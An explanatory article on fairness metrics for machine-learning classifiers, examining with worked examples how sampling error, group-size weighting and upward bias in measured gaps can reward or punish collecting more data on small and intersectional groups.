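# Do fairness metrics reward or punish collecting more data on minority groups?

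## How a fairness metric can change what data people collect

A fairness metric is a number, or a pass-or-fail rule, that summarises how differently a model performs across groups of people. The model might be a classifier that sorts loan applicants into those likely and unlikely to repay, or software that ranks candidates for a job. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as women or members of an ethnic minority. Agencies that buy risk-scoring tools and firms that file reports under anti-discrimination rules produce audits built on such metrics, according to Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*

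A firm can lose a contract or face a lawsuit over a bad fairness score, so it has a reason to change the score. It can do this by improving the model or by changing how much data it has on a small group, which can move the score even when the model stays the same.

Most of the metrics in question start from group performance, written m(G): the model's accuracy, or some other rate, computed only on members of group G. A performance gap is the difference in group performance between two groups, or between one group and the whole population. Nobody expects gaps of exactly zero, so the person who sets the rule also picks a tolerance, ε, the largest gap that still counts as a pass. A common form of the rule is then

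|m(G) − m(all)| ≤ ε for every group G.

Suppose a bank tests a classifier on 425 past applicants, 400 from group A and 25 from group B. It classifies 320 of the 400 correctly (80%) and 18 of the 25 (72%), for an overall accuracy of 338 out of 425, or 79.5%. Group A's accuracy differs from the overall figure by half a percentage point, and group B's differs by 7.5 points. If the fairness metric allows a difference of at most 5 points, the classifier fails only because of group B.

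The two gaps differ so much because group A makes up 94% of the sample and therefore largely determines the overall figure. For accuracy, a group's gap to the whole equals its gap to everyone else multiplied by 1 − α(G), where α(G) is the group share, the proportion of people in G. For a small group that factor is close to 1, so an auditor gets nearly the same gap from either comparison.

### Sampling error

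The bank's 25 people from group B stand in for all the applicants from B it will see later, and 25 people are a rough guide. The standard error measures how rough: it is the typical distance between a proportion found in a sample and the true one. For a true proportion p and a sample of n people it is

SE = √(p(1−p)/n).

Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 80% for both groups. The standard error is √(0.16/25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, for the 25 people in group B, and √(0.16/400) = 0.02, or 2 points, for the 400 people in group A. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every test score of a language model. He also gives the usual rule that a range extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true value about 95% of the time. The range extends nearly 16 points each way for group B and about 4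 for group A.

Group B's 72% is therefore one standard error below 80%, a difference of two wrong answers out of 25. A classifier that is right 80% of the time for members of B would still get 18 or fewer out of 25 right in about 22% of such tests. If the bank had tested 400 people from B and found 72%, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the same classifier would score that low in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

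When an auditor compares two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Here it is 8.2 points, nearly all of it from group B. If the bank tested 40,000 people from group A instead of 400, it would fall only to 8.0. The bank needs to test more people from group B, but each additional person reduces the error by less, and halving group B's standard error takes four times as many people.

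The formula also understates uncertainty in very small samples. If the classifier happened to be right about all 25 people, the estimated standard error would be zero, as though the bank knew the true rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small test sets and found that even with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range from about 87% to 100% for 25 right out of 25.

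Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that a fixed tolerance treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000. The smaller group can easily exceed the tolerance by chance, and sampling noise on average makes a gap look larger than it is.

### Incentive compatibility

The bank can go from failing the test to passing it without changing its classifier. If it drops the 25 members of group B from the test, or never records who belongs to B, A is the only group left and the gap is zero.

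Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, made it a requirement on fairness metrics that they should not invite this. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2024, and volume 279 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR) carried it in 2025. The requirement is one of several desiderata, conditions that a good way of measuring fairness for small groups ought to meet. They call it incentive compatibility, and it has two halves:

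- A metric should not look better merely because data on a group are missing, nor worse merely because someone collected more.
- A metric should not reward deliberate errors, meaning predictions that the developer knows to be wrong.

The term "incentive compatible" comes from economics, where it describes a mechanism, such as an auction, in which every participant does best by reporting their true preferences. Himmelreich and colleagues use it more loosely. Nobody in their setting reports preferences, and their requirement concerns only the incentives a metric creates for handling data and predictions.

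The word "merely" in the first half is important. If the bank tests another 375 people from group B and learns that the classifier serves that group worse, a worse score is correct. But if the bank suspects this beforehand, it may decide not to test them. So even a metric that is perfectly accurate about the data it is given can discourage people from collecting more.

Allowing for statistical uncertainty can make this worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a metric that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. An auditor computes a range for the gap, as above, and the unfairness score is the distance from zero to the nearest end of that range, or zero if the range includes zero. In the bank example, the range for the 8-point gap easily includes zero, so the score is zero. If the bank had data on 400 people from group B, with accuracy still at 72%, the range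 would run from about 2 to 14 points and the score would be about 2. The classifier and the observed gap would be the same, but the bank would look less fair because it had gathered more evidence. It is reasonable to avoid accusing anyone based on little data, but this metric still gives the bank a reason not to collect more.

The second half describes a cruder method, in which the bank could change the classifier's answers for 32 members of group A from right to wrong. Group A's accuracy drops to 288 out of 400, or 72%, the same as group B's. Every gap is now zero, so the classifier passes at any tolerance, but 32 people are worse off and nobody in group B has gained.

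Few developers would do this by hand, but a standard repair method can produce a similar result automatically. Tomar tested equalized-odds threshold optimization, which gives each group its own cut-off so that error rates match across groups, on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the population as a whole and in the worst-off group. On a measure that weights positive and negative cases equally, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-off group. The method can equalise error rates only at a level the model can reach for the group it serves worst, so it worsens the error rates of the other groups to match. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down.

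Nobody in that experiment was cheating, but an auditor who also checked accuracy would have caught most of the problem. Of the cases in which the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the original model's accuracy. Requiring a minimum accuracy alongside a gap metric therefore makes it much harder to satisfy the metric by making predictions worse.

### What "more data" can mean

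Advice to "collect more data on minorities" runs together three kinds of data, with different effects and often different owners.

Training data are the examples a developer uses to build a model. Adding examples from group B may change m(B) itself, because the model has more to learn from. The developer usually chooses the training data and pays for them.

Evaluation data are the examples used to test the finished model and compute the metric. Collecting more of them improves the measurement but doesn't change the model or its true performance for group B. The developer controls these data in an in-house test, but an outside auditor can bring a separate test set, and a regulator can specify how many people from each group a test must include.

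Computing a fairness metric also requires records of who belongs to which group. A bank may hold thousands of test cases from group B, but it cannot compute m(B) if it doesn't know which ones they are. Often the organization that deals with the people directly, such as an employer or a hospital, holds these records. Tomar writes that most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete records because they never collected them, because people declined to give the information, or because the files are inconsistent. In some settings, the gaps are larger for some groups than for others.

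Losing group records can matter at one stage but hardly at all at another. Tomar hid some or all of the group labels when training and adjusting models but kept every label for the evaluation. The audit then recommended a different method in 37.3% of comparisons. An ordinary rerun with all the labels, but a new random seed and freshly sampled rows, changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. Because the evaluation always had complete labels, the result does not show that an auditor can do without them.

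Whether an incentive to collect data has any effect depends on who controls the data. A rule that marks a developer down for missing group records achieves little if the developer may not legally hold them, and lawmakers decide what developers may hold. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and widened the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias.

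The limit of strict necessity protects privacy, which Himmelreich and colleagues grant may be a good reason not to collect data on a group. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports on membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Across all the datasets and models tested, the smallest groups were the most exposed and larger groups tended to be safer. This comparison is between different groups, so it doesn't show whether adding members to a small group would protect the people already in it. In January 2026, while the amendments were still a proposal, Europe's data protection authorities asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

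Incentive compatibility requires only that a hospital not get a better fairness score for deciding not to ask patients about their ethnicity. It does not determine how much data anyone should collect, and the hospital may be right not to ask.

### Why intersectional groups are small

Much of the trouble comes from intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women over 50. Auditors have good reason to examine these groups, because a model can perform equally well for men and women, and for Black and white people, but still perform badly for Black women. An audit that reports race and sex separately will miss this.

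The number of these groups doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute, so three attributes give 8 groups and ten give 1,024. With ten attributes, even a test set of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten people per group. Many real attributes have more than two values, which raises the count further. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in one European example. Testing 25 people from each would take 64,800 people, even if an auditor could find them in equal numbers, and testing 400 from each would take more than a million.

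Demographic groups differ in size, and those defined by more than one attribute can be very small. If 10% of the population has one attribute, 10% has another, and the two are unrelated, only 1% has both. An auditor who samples at random needs about 2,500 people to find 25 with both attributes, and about 40,000 to find 400.

Some groups are too small for any result to show that a model mistreats them. Ferrara and colleagues call this size threshold a resolution limit and calculate it for one common test, which compares how often a classifier rejects members of a group with how often it rejects everyone else. If the classifier rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections before the test counts it as disadvantaged. If it rejects 90% overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any group with fewer than 35 members, even when the classifier rejects all of them.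 On standard fairness datasets, combining just two attributes was enough to produce groups for which existing metrics reported unfairness that the data could not support.

The same noise can also affect the trained model. Many training methods penalise a model for every gap in the training data, regardless of the group's size. Training then reduces accuracy to close gaps that arose only by chance, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls fairness overfitting. An auditor or developer with thousands of tiny groups has to decide how much each one should count. One early approach was to weight each group's gap by the group's share of the population.

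## A subgroup audit that weights unfairness by group size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted an audit to cover every group that a combination of protected attributes can define. They start with a classifier that is fair to each race and each sex but not to their combinations. In their example, half the people are black and half white, half are men and half women, and race and sex are unrelated. The classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

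Ordinary training can produce the same pattern as this artificial example. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four datasets to have roughly equal false positive rates for each protected attribute taken separately. (A false positive rate is the proportion of truly negative cases that a classifier marks as positive.) They then searched for combinations of attributes where the rates still differed. On three of the datasets, these classifiers did much worse on subgroups than classifiers trained for subgroup fairness. On the fourth, where the task was to predict who passes the bar exam, equalising the rates for each attribute separately also roughly equalised them across combinations.

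### How the score works

The rule that Kearns and colleagues propose multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population:

α(G) · |m(G) − m(all)| ≤ ε for every group G.

The audit's rule applies to acceptance rates and false positive rates, with γ as the tolerance. Other researchers soon extended the approach to accuracy. In the gerrymandering example, each of the four combinations of race and sex makes up 0.25 of the population and has an acceptance rate 50 percentage points away from the overall rate, so each scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Men, women, black people and white people all score zero because each group's acceptance rate equals the overall rate.

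In the bank's test of 425 applicants, group B has a share of 5.9% and a gap of 7.5 points, which gives a score of 0.0044. Group A has a share of 94.1% and a gap of about half a point, and its score is also 0.0044. The two always agree. Written in terms of the gap to everyone else, the score is

α(G) · (1 − α(G)) · |m(G) − m(rest)|,

where m(rest) is the accuracy for everyone outside the group. Swapping the group with the rest leaves this expression unchanged.

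The score is a group's extra mistakes, relative to the overall error rate, divided by the total number of people tested. The classifier made 7 mistakes on members of B, about 1.9 more than the 5.1 or so it would have made at the overall error rate. Multiplying the score of 0.0044 by the 425 people tested gives the same 1.9.

For false positive rates, the weight is instead the proportion of the population that belongs to G and has a negative true label. A fairly large group can therefore have a small weight if few of its members have a negative true label.

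With many attributes, an auditor cannot check the groups one at a time. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the group with the highest unfairness score is computationally hard in the worst case, so they rely on methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. To train a fair classifier, they alternate between fitting a classifier and searching for the group with the highest score. If that score exceeds the tolerance, the next classifier is penalized for how it treats that group. Otherwise, training continues to reduce error. The weighting by size therefore also determines which groups receive attention during training. A group with a 1% share and a gap of 50 points scores 0.005, which ranks below a group with a 20% share and a gap of 3 points, which scores 0.006.

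One dataset used by Kearns and colleagues describes 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict which ones have high rates of violent crime. In the follow-up study, a classifier trained only for accuracy had an error rate of 12% and a worst subgroup score of 0.026. They explain this score as a 26-point difference in false positive rates for a subgroup with 10% of the population. When they allowed the error rate to rise to 16%, the worst score fell below 0.005, or less than 5 points for a subgroup of that size. But a score of 0.005 could also mean a 50-point difference for a subgroup with 1% of the population.

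### The statistical reason for the weight

Kearns and colleagues weight unfairness by group size because of sampling error. Their definition lets an auditor ignore a group if the group "or its complement" makes up only a small fraction of the population. They consider this allowance, like the tolerance for small gaps, necessary for estimating anything from a sample.

The standard error shows why the weight helps. In a sample of N people, a group with share α has about αN members, so the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1−p)/(αN)). Multiplying by α gives

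√(α · p(1−p)/N).

The standard error of a group's measured accuracy grows as the group gets smaller, but shrinks once it is weighted by the group's share of the population. Suppose a classifier with 80% accuracy is tested on 10,000 people. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the standard error is 4 percentage points before weighting and 0.04 after. For a group that makes up half the population, it is 0.57 before weighting and 0.28 after. Weighting makes chance variation in small groups so slight that an auditor can apply one tolerance to all groups without frequent false alarms from the smallest ones.

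A theorem in the paper makes this precise. If the examples are random draws from the population, then with high probability the score in the sample is close to the true score for every classifier and every group at the same time. The possible error is of the order of

√((d_H + d_G) · log n / n),

where n is the number of examples. The two quantities d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and of the group definitions, a standard measure of how many different ways a family of rules can divide up a set of examples. The share of the smallest group appears nowhere in the bound. Without the weight no such guarantee would be possible, because some groups might have one member in the sample, or none.

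### More data on a group can worsen the score

Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weight violates the first half of incentive compatibility. When a developer collects more data on a group, α(G) rises and the same gap produces a worse score. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to leave the group under-represented.

In the preprint's example, a model has an accuracy of 85% overall and 15% for group G, a gap of 0.7. If G makes up 1% of the data, the score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and G's share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The preprint gives 0.014 for the second product, a misplaced decimal point.) With a tolerance of, say, 0.05, the model passes before the data collection and fails afterwards, although it is no worse for anyone.

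The example keeps overall accuracy at 85%, which is impossible if the model's accuracy within and outside G stays the same. As G grows, its poor results pull the overall figure down. The second form of the score allows for this. When G has a 1% share, an overall accuracy of 85% means that accuracy outside G is

(0.85 − 0.01 × 0.15) / 0.99 = 0.857.

The difference between G and everyone else is then 0.707, and it stays the same as long as the model doesn't change. When G's share is 1%, the score is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.707 = 0.007. When G's share is 20%, the score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.113, and overall accuracy has fallen to about 72%. With the correction, the score rises sixteenfold instead of twentyfold, so the objection still holds.

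One reason to collect data on G is to improve the model for its members, and a better model might offset the heavier weight. It would have to be very much better. For the score at a 20% share to be no worse than 0.007, the accuracy for G must satisfy

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.857 − m(G)) ≤ 0.007,

which requires an m(G) of at least about 0.81. The developer would have to raise accuracy for G from 15% to 81% just to stay where they started. If accuracy for G reached 60%, its members would be far better off, but the score would be 0.041, almost six times the original. Smaller additions of data have the same problem. While a group is small, doubling its share almost doubles the weight, so the developer must roughly halve the gap to break even. Going from 1% to 2% in this example requires an accuracy for G of 50%.

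The penalty for adding data on G reverses once G makes up more than half of the data. The product α(1 − α) is greatest at a share of one half, where the score in the example reaches 0.177. Further data on G then lower the score, to 0.113 at 80% and 0.007 at 99%, because everyone else has become the small group that the weight discounts. The objection therefore applies to any group with less than half of the data, which includes almost every intersectional group.

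### Training data and evaluation data

Himmelreich and colleagues describe the extra data as training data. But the weight α(G) depends on the data an auditor uses to compute the score. If the auditor has a separate test set, a developer can add any number of people from G to the training data without changing α(G). The added data can then affect the score only through m(G), so the score improves if the model improves for G. The penalty arises when someone adds members of G to the evaluation data, or when a developer adds them to a single dataset and splits it at random into training and test sets, since G's share rises in both.

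In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues computed all scores on the training data, because they wanted to study how the algorithm behaves rather than how well its results carry over to new cases. In that setting, the objection holds as Himmelreich and colleagues phrase it. Adding training examples from G gives the group more weight in both the score and the penalties that shape the classifier.

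Himmelreich and colleagues' main experiment concerns two tests of their own, but they also examined what happens when there is less data about small groups, defined as those with at most 10% of the data. They removed either members of the group alone or rows from the whole dataset. They show results for four datasets: Adult (incomes in the US census), Bank (a bank's marketing calls), MEPS20 (a survey of medical spending) and Titanic (survival of the ship's passengers).

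For a finished classifier, the effect of discarding data on the Kearns score is mostly arithmetic. A group with 10% of the data and an accuracy 20 points below everyone else's scores 0.018. If an auditor discards only half of that group's rows, its share falls to 5.3% and the score to 0.010. If only a tenth of the group's rows remain, the score is 0.002. Discarding nine tenths of the whole dataset instead leaves the group's share at about 10%, and the expected score hardly changes. If anything, it rises slightly because of the extra sampling noise. So the score rewards a lack of data only when the missing rows come disproportionately from the small group, which can easily happen, for instance when a developer has recruited few of its members.

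### Taking the share from the population

Kearns and colleagues have a good reply to the argument about under-representation. They define α(G) as the probability that a person drawn at random from the population belongs to G, and they assume the data are drawn the same way. Collecting more data therefore cannot raise α(G). A larger random sample contains more people from every group in about the same proportions, which makes the score more precise but not stricter.

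An auditor who tests extra people from a small group can still follow the definition by using the group's share of all applicants instead of its share of the test set. Suppose that 5.9% of the bank's applicants belong to group B, and the bank increases the number it tests from 25 to 400, with accuracy for the group still at 72%. If the auditor uses the share in the test set, which is now one half, the unfairness score rises from 0.0044 to 0.02. If the auditor uses the share among applicants, the score stays at 0.0044, while the standard error of the difference between the groups falls from about 8 points to about 3. With more than two groups, the auditor must also reweight the accuracy for everyone outside B, so that each of the other groups counts in proportion to its number of applicants.

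This answers the objection only if auditors do it, and researchers who use the metric often take the share from whatever dataset they have. After stating the theorem about random samples, Kearns and colleagues treat their dataset of 1,994 communities as the true distribution. In the follow-up study they do the same with datasets whose composition they had changed. Two of these, Adult and Law School, contained far more examples of one outcome than of the other, so the researchers discarded examples at random until the outcomes were roughly balanced. This removes a larger share of any group in which the common outcome is especially frequent, so that group's weight shrinks. The balancing was reasonable preparation for comparing algorithms, but the resulting shares no longer describe any population.

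Some audits have no population from which to calculate a group's share. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, applied the Kearns metric to six language models using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a hand-built set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. One question describes a Black man and a White woman, and the model must choose who was trying to buy drugs or reply that the text does not settle it. Here a group's share is its proportion of the questions, which the benchmark's writers set and Boufaied and colleagues changed by selecting questions. They kept 5,232 of the 15,960 questions on race and gender, and 2,880 of the 11,160 on race and socioeconomic status. Adding more questions about Roma women would increase the weight on unfairness to them.

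The benchmark also contains many groups, which limits how high the score can go. It lists fifteen labels for race or ethnicity. If each appeared equally often with each of two genders, every combination would have a share of one thirtieth and no score could exceed about 0.03, so a score near zero would be weak evidence of fairness. Boufaied and colleagues also computed an unweighted measure, which compares the probabilities of an answer between pairs of groups, and report that outcomes could be uneven across groups even where measured disparity was low.

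Even where a population does exist, someone has to decide which one to use for measuring group size. Group B might be 6% of a bank's applicants but 15% of the residents of its region. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bank can have an accuracy gap of up to 18 points between B and everyone else if the auditor uses B's share of applicants, but only 8 points if the auditor uses its share of residents. Letting the bank choose the population therefore gives it a new way to influence its audit result.

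Weighting by a fixed population share removes the bank's incentive to avoid collecting data on B, but not its incentive to avoid attracting applicants from B. If it advertises to members of B and their share of applicants doubles from 5.9% to 11.8%, its score rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083 with the same classifier. This increase is easier to defend, because the score counts extra mistakes per person and more people now suffer the classifier's poorer performance. When the bank only tests more of its existing applicants, nobody suffers additional mistakes. The argument of Himmelreich and colleagues is therefore sound against a weight taken from a sample, but much weaker against one taken from the population.

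### The laxer standard for small groups

Their other objection applies to both kinds of share. A gap between two proportions cannot exceed 1, so a group's score cannot exceed its share. A group whose share is below ε therefore always passes, even if the classifier misclassifies all its members. Himmelreich and colleagues consider this a failure of minimal justice because the metric gives the smallest groups no protection.

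Slightly larger groups have only a little protection. The table assumes a tolerance of 0.01, a test set of 10,000 people and an accuracy of about 80%. The last column gives the largest difference between the group and everyone else that still passes the audit.

| Group share | Members tested | Standard error of group accuracy | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 4 points |
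| 10% | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 11 points |
| 5% | 500 | 1.8 points | 21 points |
| 2% | 200 | 2.8 points | 51 points |
| 1% | 100 | 4.0 points | any |

Sampling error explains only part of this leniency. The standard error in the 2% row is five times that in the first row, but the permitted gap is almost thirteen times as large. To allow every small group the same number of standard errors, an auditor would multiply each group's gap by the square root of its share, not by the share itself.

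The weight also stays the same however much data the auditor has. In a test set of a million people, a group with a 1% share has 10,000 members, and the standard error of its accuracy is 0.4 percentage points. The auditor would know the group's accuracy almost exactly, but with a tolerance of 0.01 the group would pass whatever that accuracy was. The rule doesn't link the tolerance to the sample size. Kearns and colleagues present it mainly as a choice between fairness and accuracy, which they leave to policymakers and others with a stake in the decision. They could answer that the auditor should lower the tolerance as the data grow, and their theorem would support doing so.

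The paper gives another reason for caution about small groups: nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable subset of people. After the fact, one could always define a group of exactly the people the classifier got wrong, and any imperfect classifier would be unfair to that group. This is a good reason to restrict which groups count, but the paper already does that separately by admitting only groups that fairly simple rules can define from protected attributes. Black women over 50 form such a group whether they are 1% or 10% of the population, so this reason does not support weighting groups by their share of the population.

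Weighting a gap by group size is a sensible way to set priorities, but it suits a pass-or-fail rule badly. A gap of 5 points for half the population involves more mistakes than a gap of 50 points for 1% of it, so a developer who can repair only one has reason to choose the first. But each person in the smaller group faces a risk ten times as far above the average, regardless of how few others share it.

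Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Base Metric* that the choice of weight is partly moral. Weighting by sample size reduces the influence of noisy estimates. But people often carry out fairness analyses precisely because they are concerned about small and less visible groups, and Monnier and colleagues suggest that an auditor with that concern might weight by the inverse of sample size instead. This would also reverse the incentive, since each additional member tested would reduce the group's weight. However, chance results in the smallest groups would then dominate the score. In the test set of 10,000, dividing by the share would multiply the 4-point standard error of a group with 100 members by 100, but only double the 0.6-point standard error of a group with 5,000.

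Ferrara and colleagues also criticise the share weight, citing Gohar and Cheng's observation that it "may not adequately protect small subgroups" even when they face high levels of unfairness. They add that an auditor who uses it still has to pick a threshold by hand. Their alternative compares each gap with its own standard error and uses a separate method for groups too small for the usual formula. For a group of 100 people with a standard error of 4 points, a gap of about 8 points would be enough to count as unfair, whereas the weighted rule in the table would accept any gap. Their alternative does not help groups below the resolution limit, so a developer can still benefit from testing very few people from those groups.

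## Metrics that compare performance between groups

Most fairness metrics ignore group share, so an 8-point gap counts the same however few people it affects. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the incentive these equality-based metrics create depends on whether the estimated gap is larger than the true one. More data tends to move the estimate towards the truth, which improves the score if the estimate was too high and worsens it if it was too low. They conclude that if a model's true performance is about equal across groups, these metrics encourage its developer to collect more data.

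That leaves open how often the estimate is too high, though *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) had already shown that it is too high on average. Lum also co-wrote the incentive paper. The 2022 result concerns the evaluation data for a finished model, whereas extra training data might also change the true gap.

### Why measured gaps are too large on average

Lum and colleagues collected the formulas that researchers and software toolkits use to turn a list of group performances into a single number.

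| Metric | What it measures | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Max–min difference | Best group's performance minus worst group's | Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit |
| Max–min ratio | Best group's performance divided by worst group's | Fairlearn |
| Largest absolute difference | Distance from the average to the group furthest from it | Kearns and colleagues, with a weight for size |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance of the groups from their average | Some academic work |
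| Variance | Average squared distance from the average | No fairness tool that they found |
| Generalized entropy index | An economists' measure of inequality, applied to groups | IBM's and LinkedIn's toolkits |

All six metrics are biased upward because chance differences do not cancel out. Suppose two groups have the same true accuracy, but group B's measured accuracy is 8 points below group A's in one sample and 8 points above it in another. The differences average zero, but a metric that uses only the size of the difference equals 8 points in both samples.

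Jensen's inequality states this in general: for any convex (upward-curving) function, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex. If Y_k is the observed performance of group k, μ_k its true performance, and Ȳ and μ̄ the averages across groups, then

E|Y_k − Ȳ| ≥ |μ_k − μ̄|,

where E denotes the average over many possible samples. Lum and colleagues use this argument for the mean absolute deviation and the largest absolute difference.

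For the variance they can calculate the size of the bias. With K groups and a standard error of σ_k for group k, the sum of squared distances from the average is, in expectation,

Σ(μ_k − μ̄)² + Σσ_k² − (1/K)·Σσ_k².

The first term is the true spread, and the second is the sampling noise in each group. The third is a small deduction, because the average Ȳ contains some of the same noise. Dividing by K − 1 gives

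E[variance of observed performance] = true variance + (1/K)·Σσ_k².

The last term is the average sampling variance. For a proportion such as accuracy, σ_k² is μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of people tested in the group. Testing more people from any group therefore reduces the expected score, with the largest reductions for the smallest groups. At an accuracy of 80%, adding ten people to a group of 10 lowers the expected score 45 times as much as adding ten people to a group of 90.

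Lum and colleagues used simulations to check the metrics that are harder to analyze mathematically. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower limit and 0.9, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All six metrics overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew as the number of groups increased and each group became smaller. If a model's true performance varies equally across 40 language groups and 15 age groups, an auditor could wrongly conclude that it treats people less equally by language than by age.

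A second set of simulations fixed the number of groups at 100. When each group has 50 people and a true accuracy of 0.8, the true variance between groups is zero, but the noise term is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, equivalent to a typical deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The max–min difference, which compares the best and worst groups, would be much larger, averaging roughly 28 points by chance alone. If the same 5,000 people were split into groups ranging from 10 to 90 people, the noise term would be about 0.0044.

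The bias matters less when the true differences are large. Lum and colleagues also simulated 100 groups with true accuracies from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives a true variance of about 0.055. With 50 people per group, noise adds only about 0.004 to that, or 7%. The developer of a nearly fair model therefore gains most, in relative terms, from testing more people.

### The expected score and the chance of passing

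A lower expected gap doesn't always mean a better chance of passing the audit. The following example is not from any of the papers; its figures come from the standard error formula and a normal approximation. A developer tests a classifier on 10,000 people from a large group and a varying number from a small group. The classifier's true accuracy for the large group is 80%, and the audit allows a gap of up to 5 points. True accuracy for the small group is also 80% in the first pair of results, but only 70% in the second.

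| People tested from the small group | Expected gap (true gap 0) | Chance of passing (true gap 0) | Expected gap (true gap 10) | Chance of passing (true gap 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 points | 47% | 11.3 points | 24% |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 79% | 10.0 points | 14% |
| 400 | 1.6 points | 99% | 10.0 points | 2% |
| 1,600 | 0.9 points | over 99% | 10.0 points | under 1% |

For any model, adding one more person to a sample lowers the expected gap between the two groups or leaves it unchanged in both cases. The accuracy in a sample of 26 people, for example, equals the average of the 26 accuracies found by leaving out one person at a time. By Jensen's inequality, the gap in the full sample cannot exceed the average gap in those smaller samples.

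More data, however, eventually makes a pass almost certain if the true gap is within the tolerance and a failure almost certain if it is outside. The worse classifier, which has a true gap of 10 points, passes about a quarter of the time with 25 people, because a small sample can hide the gap by chance. With 400 people, this rarely happens. A true gap close to the tolerance needs much more data to give a reliable result. A classifier with a 6-point gap still passes about 33% of the time with 400 people and 20% with 1,600.

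The developer's incentive to test more people therefore depends on the form of the rule. If a hospital buys whichever product has the smallest measured gap, each vendor can expect to do better by testing more people. If the hospital buys any product that passes a fixed tolerance, a vendor with a poor model is better off testing as few people as possible.

Developers rarely know the true gap, but they may have some idea of it. Suppose a developer thinks the true gap is either 0 or 10 points and can test either 25 people or 400. Testing 400 gives the better chance of passing if the developer believes the model has more than about a 30% chance of being fair. A rule with a fixed tolerance therefore encourages developers who are reasonably confident in their models to collect more data and discourages those who suspect a problem, even though an auditor would most want the second group to collect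 it.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that single estimates of a gap cause false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. The table shows missed disparities in small groups too. With 25 people, a classifier with no true gap fails 53% of the time and one with a 10-point gap passes 24% of the time, so a pass or fail is weak evidence of whether a classifier has a gap.

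The normal approximation is least accurate for the group of 25, where accuracy can only be a multiple of 4 points. An exact calculation gives chances of passing of about 54% and 31% instead of 47% and 24%, and raises the break-even probability from 30% to 40%. It also shows that the chance of passing does not rise smoothly with sample size. With no true gap, it falls from 54% to 51% when the developer tests 30 people instead of 25, because only three results pass in either case (19, 20 or 21 right out of 25, and 23, 24 or 25 out of 30) and each is slightly less likely in the larger sample. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) call this uneven pattern jaggedness and find it in many common performance measures.

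All these figures assume that the developer fixes the sample size in advance. A developer who can check the results first will stop after a favourable one and continue after an unfavourable one. With a true gap of 10 points, a developer who tested three separate samples of 25 and reported only the best would pass more than half the time. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the developer to declare the sample size beforehand and report every test.

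### When the comparison is with the whole

The rule that Himmelreich and colleagues treat as typical compares each group's performance with performance on the whole dataset, including the group itself. As a small group's share of the test set grows, the overall figure moves closer to the group's own, so the rule gives a second reward for collecting data on that group, unrelated to noise.

In the first test, with 25 people from group B, the bank's classifier failed a 5-point tolerance because its accuracy for group B was 7.5 points below its overall accuracy. If the bank tests 400 people from group B, as many as from group A, and accuracy for group B is still 72%, overall accuracy falls from 79.5% to 76%. Both groups are then 4 points from the overall figure, so the classifier passes, even though the bank has much stronger evidence than before of an 8-point difference between the groups.

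Incentive compatibility does not rule this out, since it forbids only penalizing data collection and rewarding a lack of data. But the effect makes the tolerance misleading. If a test set has equal numbers from two groups, a 5-point limit on each group's distance from the overall figure allows the groups to differ by 10 points. An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the groups directly, or by weighting the overall figure by each group's share of the population instead of its share of the test set.

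### Correcting the bias

Because Lum and colleagues know the size of the bias in the variance, they can subtract it. Their corrected estimator is

variance of observed performance − (1/K)·Σσ̂_k²,

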